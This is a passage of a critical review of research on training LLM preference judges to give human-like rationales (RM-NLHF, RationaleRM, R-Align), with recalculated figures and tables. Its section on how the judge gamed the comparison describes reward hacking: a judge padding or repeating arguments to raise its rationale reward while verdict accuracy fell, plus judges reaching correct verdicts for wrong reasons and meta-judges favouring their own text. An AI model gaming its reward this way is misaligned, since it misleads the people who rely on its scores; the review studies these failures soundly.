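To test this transfer at full scale, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on all 164,062 pairs and evaluated it on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the held-out part of HelpSteer3. They report an average score of 64.8 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the same judge trained on the same data without the rationale reward.

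The first figure doesn't match the seven RM-NLHF scores beside it, which average 63.4 per cent. The same scores and mismatched average appear in two of the paper's tables, where all the other averages are correct to within rounding. Either someone miscalculated the average or one of the seven scores is a misprint. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026, but the abstract on the conference's site contains no figures to check against.

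| 7B judge | Average as printed | Average of the seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| No rationale reward | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Rationale reward for wrong verdicts too | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Meta-judge also trained on pairs without critiques | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Going by the seven scores, the rationale reward adds 1.9 points, not 3.2. The gain is still believable because the judge improved on all seven benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on LitBench (a test of creative writing) to 3.2 points on RewardBench 2.

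The other two comparisons are less convincing. Wang and colleagues describe a substantial loss of accuracy when the judge can earn the rationale reward even when its verdict is wrong. With the recalculated average, the loss shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6, and the version that allows this scored higher on two of the seven benchmarks. The training curves are stronger evidence. Both versions progressed similarly at first, but the one that rewarded rationales with wrong verdicts later stagnated or declined.

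The paper also concludes that the meta-judge should learn from HelpSteer3 alone. The alternative was to train it on the pairs without critiques as well, with a target of 0 for wrong verdicts and $1 + \lambda/2$ for correct ones. After the recalculation, the two versions differ by 0.1 points, which is too little to justify preferring either.

Comparisons with other judges are weaker evidence for the effect of the rationale reward, because the training data differ. RM-NLHF leads the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge by 5.9 points, but the version without a rationale reward also leads it, by 4.0. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge averaged 73.0 per cent, against 70.4 for the RM-R1 judge of that size. The paper's ablation covers only the small judge, so it is unclear how much of this lead comes from the critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, retrained RM-NLHF as a baseline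 and report better results for their own method.

Classic reward models still did better at the small size. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, which outputs only a score, averaged 68.7 per cent on the same benchmarks. But the larger judge did better than a classic model with 70 billion parameters, which averaged 71.8 per cent.

### How the judge gamed the comparison

Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall, the share of the human arguments that the judge finds, before switching to F1. With recall as the reward, the judge learned to write far too many arguments, and the reward rose during training while benchmark scores fell. For example, if the human critique has two core arguments, a rationale with twenty arguments that includes both has a recall of 1 but an F1 of 0.18.

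F1 failed in a different way after long training. The judge started to repeat identical arguments, its outputs became excessively long, and the rationale reward rose while the verdict reward fell. The researchers had instructed the comparing model to count only unique arguments, but this was evidently not enough, so they added the repetition check that now comes first. It blocks the one exploit they had seen, but further training might produce others, such as rewording one point several times.

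With the check in place, the judge's rationales changed as intended. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, they contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained only on verdicts. Words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" appeared more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less often. The share of correct verdicts with flawed rationales also fell, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge was trained to increase overlap with human critiques, and the same overlap determines whether a rationale counts as flawed.

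### Policies trained with the judge

Wang and colleagues also ran a more independent test, checking whether the judge produces a better policy. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 prompts for 100 steps, one with the RM-NLHF judge and one with the judge trained only on verdicts. GRPO needs a number for each answer, but the judges compare answers in pairs. Each judge therefore compared its policy's answers to a prompt in a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after its second defeat, and the results became the rewards.

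Four language models then compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard v2. On average, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3 per cent of the comparisons, lost 39.4 per cent and tied the rest. It won more often than it lost with all four models as graders, but the margins varied widely.

| Grader | RM-NLHF policy wins | Outcome-only policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7 | 34.4 |
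| GPT-5.1 | 55.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers, so the result can't be explained by language models' frequent preference for long ones. The tournament uses only verdicts, so the policy never learns from the rationales themselves. Training on rationales must therefore have improved the judge's verdicts on the policy's own answers. One would expect this if outcome-only judges rely on cues like formatting, which a policy can learn to supply. The 13-point gap looks large compared with the 1.9-point gain on benchmarks. Benchmarks may understate how much judges differ on answers from a policy in training, or the gap may partly be luck, since the comparison involves only one policy per judge.

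RM-NLHF was also better than the outcome-only judge at choosing among finished answers. Wang and colleagues had a model write several solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, a programming test, and let a judge pick one. Without any selection, the model solved 77.1 per cent of the problems. As the number of solutions to choose from rose from two to eight, the score fell from 76.3 to 75.0 per cent with the outcome-only judge but rose from 77.0 to 86.0 per cent with RM-NLHF. The gap was much smaller on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where choosing among eight solutions gave 67.6 per cent with RM-NLHF and 66.0 per cent with the outcome-only judge.

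A final experiment used the rationales to revise answers. The RM-NLHF judge picked the two best answers, and then it and the outcome-only judge each wrote a rationale about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro used each judge's rationale to write a new answer, under instructions to change only what the rationale called for. Because both judges worked from the same two answers, any difference in the results comes from their rationales. The new answers solved 87.2 per cent of the HumanEval+ problems with RM-NLHF's rationales and 82.3 per cent with the outcome-only judge's. On MATH500, the scores were 68.4 and 67.0 per cent, respectively.

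### What the method costs

The comparisons and the meta-judge add to the training time. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, a training step took 156 seconds with outcome-only training and 289 with RM-NLHF. Running the comparisons while the judge was still generating other judgements cut this to 196 seconds, 26 per cent more than outcome-only training. At that rate, the full run of 1,200 steps takes about 65 hours on 32 graphics processors, instead of 52. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, the increase was 17 per cent.

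Developers also have to pay for gpt-5-mini, which Wang and colleagues used because their own models were not good enough at comparing critiques. They suggest that a stronger judge could compare the critiques itself. The human critiques are harder to replace. HelpSteer3's annotators may not share the preferences of people in other regions or cultures, and a meta-judge trained on their critiques would apply the annotators' priorities to every other dataset.

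## RationaleRM: matching human reasons one by one

In RM-NLHF, the comparing model has to pick out the arguments in two pieces of free text for every judgement. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to turn the human feedback on each pair into a checklist of separate reasons in advance. The judge gets a higher reward when it recovers more of the checklist. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, released its code under the name RationaleRM and published the work at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing.

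### Splitting feedback into single reasons

The feedback again comes from HelpSteer3. The wider collection has longer comments on each answer in addition to the short justifications. GPT-5 receives the conversation, both answers and the comments, and writes the checklist. Each item has to state one specific fault that the annotators mentioned and that is present in the answers. GPT-5 merges duplicates, leaves out vague or contradictory remarks, and may not add criticism of its own.

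In one example, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. According to reply A, Geoffrey Howe may have called himself mesmerised by her, which would have been a metaphor. The three checklist items are all faults of reply A: the claim about Howe has no source, the reply never directly denies the hypnosis, and the discussion of metaphors is irrelevant. GPT-5 discarded an annotator's remark that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, because the remark doesn't criticise either reply.

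The checklists keep only faults, not praise. In the presentation example, they would include the complaint that one reply is clinical, but not the point that the sympathetic reply acknowledges the user's feelings.

For their benchmark, HelpSteer3-Atomic, Wang and colleagues took 250 pairs from each of the dataset's four domains. The checklists have three to seven items, 4.4 on average. They excluded shorter and longer checklists because these often come from poor feedback, but this also removes pairs where a single fault decides the preference. They inspected 93 checklists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

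### One match per reason

The judge is prompted to predict which answer human experts will favour. It lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. The paper's MetaJudge then compares the judge's list with the human checklist. For human reason $i$ and judge reason $j$, it assigns a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The score is 1 only if both reasons make the same point with the same key conditions. A judge reason that only calls an answer illogical, without saying where, scores 0.

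A pairing $\pi$ then links human reasons to judge reasons, using each reason at most once. The total for a pair of answers is the highest sum that any such pairing can reach:

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Dividing $S$ by the number of human reasons and averaging over all $N$ pairs gives the rationale consistency:

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

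Here $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of items in the $k$-th checklist. Suppose a checklist has four items, three of them about ignored instructions, and the judge writes only that answer A does not do what the user asked. A lenient meta-judge might give that remark half credit for each of the three. If all three scores counted, the judge would get 1.5 out of 4, or 0.38. One-to-one matching counts the remark only once, so the judge gets 0.5 out of 4, or 0.13. To score higher, the judge has to name the ignored instructions separately.

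In the evaluation, every judge must also give a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so a judge can't raise its score by listing more. A judge that gives five reasons can match at most five of the items on a seven-item checklist, or 71 per cent, so a perfect average is impossible.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a request for advertisements. A user wants ads for something called Tips, with the message that you should play your game in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100". Reply A has four ads with hashtags. Reply B has three labelled options under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The human checklist has four items:

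- Reply A leaves out the name Tips.
- Reply A uses hashtags, which are out of place in an ad.
- Reply A goes over 100 characters.
- Reply B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The annotators and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, all preferred B. The larger model, o3, gave as its reasons that at least two of A's ads are 110–120 characters long, that A never mentions Tips, and that B drops the idea of playing in advance. These match three of the four reasons on the checklist, so o3 scored 0.75. The reasons from o3-mini were that B's heading mentions the character limit, that its emoji are appealing, and that it separates the options clearly. None of these is on the checklist, so o3-mini scored 0.

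The longest two ads have 119 and 120 characters with their hashtags, so o3's claim about length is correct. But the user never said the limit was in characters. All four ads together have about 65 words. If the user meant words, both replies comply and the third human reason is wrong, but the measure would still reward a judge for repeating it.

### Nineteen models and no human baseline

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models in this way, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' verdicts were right on roughly 76 to 82 per cent of the pairs, while their rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. The two measures generally rose together, with some exceptions. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro, despite similar accuracy.

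The paper concludes that verdict accuracy no longer separates the best models and that rationale consistency does. The first claim is plausible, because on 1,000 pairs chance alone can move an accuracy of 80 per cent by about 2.5 points in either direction. The second claim needs more evidence than a wide spread in consistency scores, because an irrelevant measure, such as the number of commas in each rationale, would also separate the models.

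One check of the scores' reliability was to replace Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the meta-judge. The models' scores hardly changed ($R^2$ = 0.983, with a typical difference of 0.006), so the averages don't depend much on which of these two meta-judges does the matching. The matches could still be wrong, because both meta-judges could make the same mistakes, and averages over many pairs can agree even if individual matches differ. Comparing their matches with matches made by people would show whether they are correct.

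The other check used a new domain, creative writing. Three annotators compared each of 350 pairs of texts, and Wang and colleagues kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed. The ranking of nine models on this set, CW-Atomic, correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on HelpSteer3-Atomic. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The same four models led both rankings, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first and third on HelpSteer3-Atomic, swapped places on CW-Atomic.

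Wang and colleagues say the best score, 0.4, leaves substantial room for improvement. Whether it does depends on how well a person would score, which they did not measure. The annotators' agreement on preferences does not show what that score would be. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who built HelpSteer3, report very high agreement on preferences (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but only after removing outliers and the most disputed pairs, and they give no figure for agreement on reasons.

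Indirect evidence suggests that annotators' reasons differ a good deal. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, extracted about 1.2 million short principles, such as clarity or accuracy, from the longer HelpSteer3 comments. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something very similar. About 100,000 remained. The ratio can't serve as a human score, because this filter was deliberately strict and followed other filters.

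The examples in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* allow a rougher estimate. In the Thatcher example, the checklist drawn from the three annotators' comments has three reasons, and the annotators raised one, two and one of them. In another example, about the plot of a television series, they raised two, one and one of four. The average share is 0.39, about the same as the best model's score. The paper abridges some of the comments, and two examples are far too few for a baseline. Still, a fourth annotator, whose comments had not gone into the checklist, would probably have scored lower. A model that scores 0.4 may therefore already be close to one person's score.

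The measure also gives every reason the same weight. In the advertising example, the hashtags count as much as the missing product name. A judge that finds only the decisive fault each time can score 0.25 on a four-item checklist, so a low score is not the same as spurious correctness, the measure that Lai and colleagues use.

### A reward for reasons in the right order

For training, Wang and colleagues converted all the human feedback in HelpSteer3 into checklists. The rationale reward is the average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

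$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \times I(k)$$

$I(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason has a match on the checklist and 0 if not. $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that have a match. Suppose the checklist has four items and three of the judge's five reasons match. If the first three match, the precision at each is 1 and the reward is 3/4, or 0.75. If the last three match, the precisions are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the reward falls to 0.36. The judge therefore learns to list the human reasons first.

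Adding a reason to the end of the list can't lower this reward, even if it matches no human reason. The limit on the number of reasons applies only in the evaluation, so a judge could pad its list during training, as RM-NLHF's judge did when recall was the reward. Wang and colleagues report no such padding.

The judge's full reward is the product of the two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

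The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so this is a gated reward. Suppose that, in the group of eight judgements from the presentation example, the three that cite empathy each recover half of the human reasons and the three that cite bullet points recover none. GRPO then gives the empathy judgements an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. A correct verdict justified by bullet points therefore gets the same advantage as a wrong verdict, whereas with RM-NLHF's bonus reward its advantage was still slightly positive.

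Gating has a drawback on hard pairs. If none of the eight judgements recovers a human reason, every reward is 0, and the judge learns nothing from the pair even if six verdicts are right and two are wrong. A bonus reward would still train it to prefer the correct verdicts.

RationaleRM and RM-NLHF both count matching arguments, so the methods differ less than Wang and colleagues suggest in their preprint, where they describe RM-NLHF as relying on the semantic similarity of critiques. RationaleRM adds a fixed checklist, one-to-one matching, credit for order, and the gate. It has no counterpart to RM-NLHF's learned meta-judge for pairs without critiques, so every training pair needs human reasons, which Wang and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using the method on a larger scale.

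### Better verdicts and better policies

The experiments started from two Qwen3 models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Each was trained twice with GRPO, and only the reward differed between the two runs. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, outcome-only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| 14B, gated reward | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
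| 30B, outcome-only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| 30B, gated reward | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

These gains are larger than RM-NLHF's, although the benchmarks and base models differ. Most of the improvement comes from JudgeBench. The paper reports gains of more than 7 points there for both judges, but the gains in its table are 9.1 and 6.3 points. JudgeBench has only 350 comparisons, so the larger judge's 6.3-point gain amounts to 22 more correct answers. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the improvement could be luck, but both judges improved on both benchmarks.

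Wang and colleagues stress the gains on code, which they attribute to the code in HelpSteer3. They argue that a judge doesn't learn what makes code correct from labels alone, whereas human reasons point to the actual bugs. The larger judge's results fit this explanation, as its score on JudgeBench's coding questions rose from 76.2 to 95.2 per cent. But the smaller judge gained only 4.8 points on those questions, against 12.5 in mathematics and 11.1 in general knowledge, so the explanation must be incomplete.

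The larger judge also scored slightly higher than GRAM-R², which was trained on far more data and averages 83.4 on the same two benchmarks. The two started from different base models, so this comparison is less informative than the one with outcome-only training.

To test the effect on a policy, Wang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter base model some training in following instructions. They then trained it for 90 steps with each of the larger judges and measured the results on Arena-Hard v2.

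| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained with the outcome-only judge | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained with the gated-reward judge | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The 7-point lead in creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals. The 2-point difference on the hard prompts may be due to chance, because the intervals overlap (17.5 to 20.9 for the outcome-only judge and 19.6 to 23.4 for the other). Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain constraints, such as required elements or a word limit, which a policy can ignore more easily if its judge doesn't check them. In the advertising example, a judge like o3-mini rewards a heading saying the text will keep to the word limit, so a policy can earn that reward without keeping to it.

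### How outcome-only training erodes the reasons

The rationales got worse under outcome-only training, which doesn't reward them. The table compares the judge before training with the two trained versions. DeepSeek-R1 measured the consistency and labelled any flaws in each reason.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3-Atomic | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
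| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Reasons about style only | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |

After outcome-only training, the judge more often wrote that the code had a logical error, without saying where, or that answer B was more detailed. Wang and colleagues argue that finding the faulty line takes effort while a vague impression often leads to the same verdict, so the reward does little to encourage careful checking. The two judges' verdicts were about equally accurate on the training data throughout, but their accuracy differed on the benchmarks, as one would expect if the outcome-only judge had learned cues that work mainly on familiar pairs.

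The decay may be less severe than it appears from the lists, because the meta-judge scores only the list and not the chain of reasoning that each judge writes before it. An outcome-only judge could check the answers carefully in its reasoning and then summarise the result in a vague sentence.

The improvement under the gated reward also calls for some caution, because the paper uses HelpSteer3-Atomic for both training and evaluation and describes no held-out part. The judge may therefore have learned some of the test's checklists. In creative writing, which it had not trained on, its consistency rose only from 0.239 to 0.253, and on 207 pairs that could be noise. Its advantage over the outcome-only judge, which scored 0.168, is more substantial. Outside the training domain, then, the rationale reward mainly prevented the decay and added little to what the model could already do. One-sided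 praise nearly disappeared partly because the checklists contain only faults. The checklists can't explain the outcome-only judge's rise to 62 per cent, because it never trained on them.

One of the paper's examples shows both the decay and a weakness in the matching. A user asks for a list of moves for a video-game character. The annotators faulted reply B for getting the setting's name wrong, formatting inconsistently, and omitting a section on unique abilities. The judge was credited with one of these reasons before training, none after outcome-only training, and all three after training with the gated reward. But the outcome-only judge also listed two real misspellings in reply B, which didn't count because they weren't on the checklist. It praised reply A for including the section on unique abilities, which is the third human reason stated as praise for A instead of criticism of B. That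 didn't count either, although similar praise for the better reply counted as a match in the Thatcher example.

Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers instead to a model that has aims of its own and hides them during training so that its developers won't change them. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a judge is hiding anything.

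### What happens without the gate

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts began to contradict them. For example, the judge would list the faults of answer A and then choose A. This happened in 7.8 per cent of cases, against 0.9 per cent with the gated reward. The rationale reward scores only the list of reasons, so it doesn't train the judge to choose the answer those reasons support.

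Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. This produced the most accurate judge, with an average of 85.5 per cent on the two benchmarks, but its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5 per cent of cases. A judgement that matches half of the checklist but reaches the wrong verdict earns 0.4, twice as much as a correct verdict with no matching reasons. They think the judge learned to earn the two rewards separately.

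People rarely contradict themselves in this way. In a test for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, annotators read only a written rationale, without the question or the answers, and said which answer it favoured. For rationales written by people, they identified the writer's preference 99 per cent of the time. *PRIMEAPE* therefore recommends measuring a judge's agreement with people separately from the agreement between its verdict and its rationale. The judge trained on the sum illustrates the need for both measures, since it did best on the benchmarks but contradicted itself most often. A policy trained only on such a judge's verdicts might still do well, though Wang and colleagues did not train one. Anyone who reads the judge's rationales to find out why an answer won would be misled about one time in six.

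## R-Align: gold judgements and the measure of spurious correctness

RM-NLHF and RationaleRM reward a judge for recovering the reasons people gave. In R-Align, Lai and colleagues check only whether the judge's rationale names the reason that decides the comparison. They took up this question after two judges with almost the same benchmark scores had very different effects on a policy.

### Equal scores, different policies

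Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose open model with no special training as a judge. RRM-32B is more than twice its size and was built for judging. Guo, Chi and colleagues (*Reward Reasoning Model*, 2025) made RRM-32B by applying outcome-only training to a Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1 per cent of pairs and RRM-32B on 74.7 per cent. The scores were 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, and 65.2 and 65.1 on the human preferences in PPE. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, keeping everything else the same. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

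RRM-32B doesn't harm every policy trained with it. Guo and colleagues used it to label answers for DPO, and the policy's score on the original Arena-Hard rose from 18.3 to 55.4, compared with 51.9 when the labels came from GPT-4o. It also worked as a reward in reinforcement learning on questions from a reasoning dataset. Lai and colleagues took their prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out chatbots. Many of those prompts have no single right answer, which may make a judge easier to exploit.

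A mismatch between the base models of the judge and the policy could also explain the collapse. Malik and colleagues found that classic reward models can produce poor policies when they come from a different base model than the policy. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the Qwen3-8B policy, while RRM-32B descends from an older Qwen generation by way of DeepSeek. With only two judges, the experiment can't separate this explanation from Lai and colleagues' explanation that RRM-32B often reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

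### How Gemini writes the gold judgements

To test their explanation, Lai and colleagues needed a reference rationale for every pair in the three benchmarks. They had Gemini 3 Pro write each one in one of two ways, depending on whether people had explained their preferences.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the comments of three human annotators into one judgement. It receives these comments with the conversation and both answers, along with instructions to treat the annotators' findings as fact and not to re-evaluate the answers itself. It has to follow the majority's preference. Where the annotators disagree, it must give objective errors more weight than matters of taste, and little weight to quibbles about wording. The finished judgement lists what the user asked for and the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then states the decisive difference, without mentioning the annotators.

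Annotators should rarely disagree about the winner, because Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had already excluded the most disputed pairs. Ratings run from −3 to 3, with no zero, and the three kept for each pair differ by at most two points. These three can therefore favour different answers only if they consist of −1s and 1s, and their average then rounds to a tie. So on every pair with a winner, all three annotators chose the same answer. Their reasons can still differ, and their mistakes, such as the possible misreading of the limit in the advertising example, carry over to Gemini's output.

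RewardBench 2 and PPE have labels but no rationales, so Gemini writes the gold judgements for them. It gets the prompt, both answers and the label, and has to explain why the labelled winner is better, without choosing a winner itself. Its instructions put accuracy and instruction following ahead of style, but if the answers don't differ in any important way, it must explain how tone, brevity or formatting justifies the label. The gold judgement for such a pair could therefore rest on formatting such as bullet points.

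### How the meta-judge decides

Gemini 3 Pro is also the meta-judge. It reads the prompt, the two answers, the gold judgement and the judge's rationale, and proceeds in three steps:

1. It extracts the decisive reasons from the gold judgement, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction, and skips generic remarks.
2. It checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names those reasons.
3. It accepts the rationale if the reasoning agrees, even in different words. It rejects a rationale that misses the key errors, invents reasons or contradicts the gold judgement.

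The rationale about bullet points from the presentation example fails at the second step. So does a vague remark that one answer is more detailed, if the gold judgement points to a specific mistake.

The result is binary, whereas RationaleRM's meta-judge can give partial credit. Additional reasons do not lower the result as long as they are true, but RM-NLHF's F1 score penalises them. This favours judges that write a lot, because a long list of observations is more likely than a single sentence to include the decisive one.

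### Label accuracy, spurious correctness and fidelity

Lai and colleagues combine the verdict and the meta-judge's decision into three measures. For pair $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the meta-judge accepts the rationale and 0 if not. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{N}, \qquad \text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-m_i)}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{N}$$

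Label accuracy is the usual benchmark score. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails the check, and the fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass. It follows that

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B's verdict was correct on 74.1 per cent of pairs, but 40.0 per cent of those correct verdicts were spurious, meaning that the rationale missed the decisive reason. For every 1,000 pairs, that is 741 correct verdicts, of which about 296 are spurious. The other 445 give a fidelity score of 44.5 per cent.

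Spurious correctness leaves out wrong verdicts, so a judge can lower it without giving better reasons. If Qwen3-14B got 100 of its 296 spurious verdicts wrong instead, its spurious correctness would fall to 31 per cent, but its fidelity would stay the same. Fidelity is therefore the safer measure for comparing judges of different accuracy.

The table shows a selection of the results.

| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE |
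|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 47.4 | 37.9 | 16.2 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 67.1 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 73.7 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

RRM-32B missed the decisive reason in more than half of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and PPE. This fits the collapse of its policy, but it doesn't show that outcome-only training caused the bad rationales. Lai and colleagues also tested two 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges. Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 50.7 per cent for the one that started from a DeepSeek-distilled model, as RRM-32B did, and 32.9 per cent for the other. The starting model therefore seems to matter a good deal.

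Part of the difference may come from how much of its reasoning a judge repeats in its answer. Models like RRM-32B reason at length before they answer, and in one example from Guo and colleagues, RRM-32B's answer is a single sentence and the verdict. Lai and colleagues define the rationale as the analysis in the judge's output, but don't specify whether it includes the earlier reasoning. If it doesn't, RRM-32B could find the decisive reason and still fail the check because it didn't repeat that reason in its answer.

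The results for other reasoning models don't settle this. Lai and colleagues report that models which reason first have markedly lower spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5's rate was 20.5 per cent without extended reasoning and 11.7 per cent with it. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was higher with reasoning on all three benchmarks, at 29.5 per cent compared with 24.9 per cent on HelpSteer3.

### Gemini graded against its own references

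Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6 per cent is not an independent result, because the same model wrote the rationale under test, wrote or merged the reference, and judged whether the two agreed. Even a fair grader would find many matches, since a model asked twice about the same pair will often give the same reasons.

The meta-judge may also be biased. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to decide whether answers met fixed criteria that a program could also check. The meta-judge likewise makes a yes-or-no decision against a fixed standard. Most models were more likely to wrongly pass an answer they had written themselves. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code from unrelated models. The bias varied widely, however, and the two larger models from Google's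 Gemma family showed hardly any on either program-checked benchmark.

R-Align's prompt doesn't tell the meta-judge which model wrote the rationale, but this probably does little to stop it favouring its own rationales. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models favoured their own answers whether or not they knew who had written them.

The problem mainly affects Gemini's own score. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have no connection to Google, so a preference for Gemini's own text wouldn't explain the 19-point gap between them.

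### Checking the meta-judge against people

Lai and colleagues also compared the meta-judge with human annotators. They took 53 HelpSteer3 pairs on which Qwen3-14B's verdict was correct and asked the annotators whether the model's rationale agreed with the gold judgement. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 score of 0.904 against the annotators' decisions.

This means about five disagreements in 53 cases. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 80 to 96 per cent. Random errors of this size couldn't produce the gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, but they are larger than the differences among the best models. All 53 rationales also came from one judge, so the check doesn't show whether the meta-judge treats a terse rationale like RRM-32B's as a person would.

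The annotators worked from the same gold judgements as Gemini, so the check tests how well Gemini compares two rationales, not whether the gold judgements are right. It covers only HelpSteer3, where the gold judgements are based on human reviews. It does not cover the label-conditioned gold judgements for RewardBench 2 and PPE.

### When the reference is a rationalisation

A label-conditioned rationale is most trustworthy when the label has a clear reason that the writer can find.

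In RewardBench 2, the bad answer in a pair usually has a real flaw. Some bad answers break an instruction that a program can check. Others contain factual errors that a model was prompted to insert, or respond to a slightly altered version of the question. Malik and colleagues also checked every mathematics item by hand. Gemini isn't told which flaw makes an answer bad, so it may cite the wrong one. Without seeing the labels, it chose the right answer in 92.0 per cent of these pairs.

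The labels in PPE are much less certain. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each label is one user's vote, given without a reason. Frick and colleagues rely on the large number of votes to reduce the influence of individual errors. This works for an accuracy score, which averages over all the votes, but each reference rationale has to explain a single vote.

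Gemini 3 Pro agreed with only 62.7 per cent of the votes when it had not seen them. For more than a third of the PPE pairs, the gold judgement therefore supports an answer that Gemini would not have chosen. Some of those votes will have been careless or a matter of taste, but the gold judgement still gives reasons for them. These gold judgements can't raise Gemini's own spurious correctness, because the measure covers only pairs on which Gemini's verdict matches the vote. On those pairs, Gemini mostly has to repeat reasons it would have given anyway, which helps explain why its figure is only 1.6 per cent.

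People also invent reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI answers and justify their choices. On some trials, the page asking for the justification presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap 91 per cent of the time, and the justifications they then wrote were as long as genuine ones. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. With their earlier reasoning still in view, nine of them almost never accepted this. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases, and models were more likely to accept it when their original preference had been weak. R-Align's instructions don't allow Gemini to object. The human result also casts some doubt on HelpSteer3, since an annotator's stated reason may not be what determined the rating.

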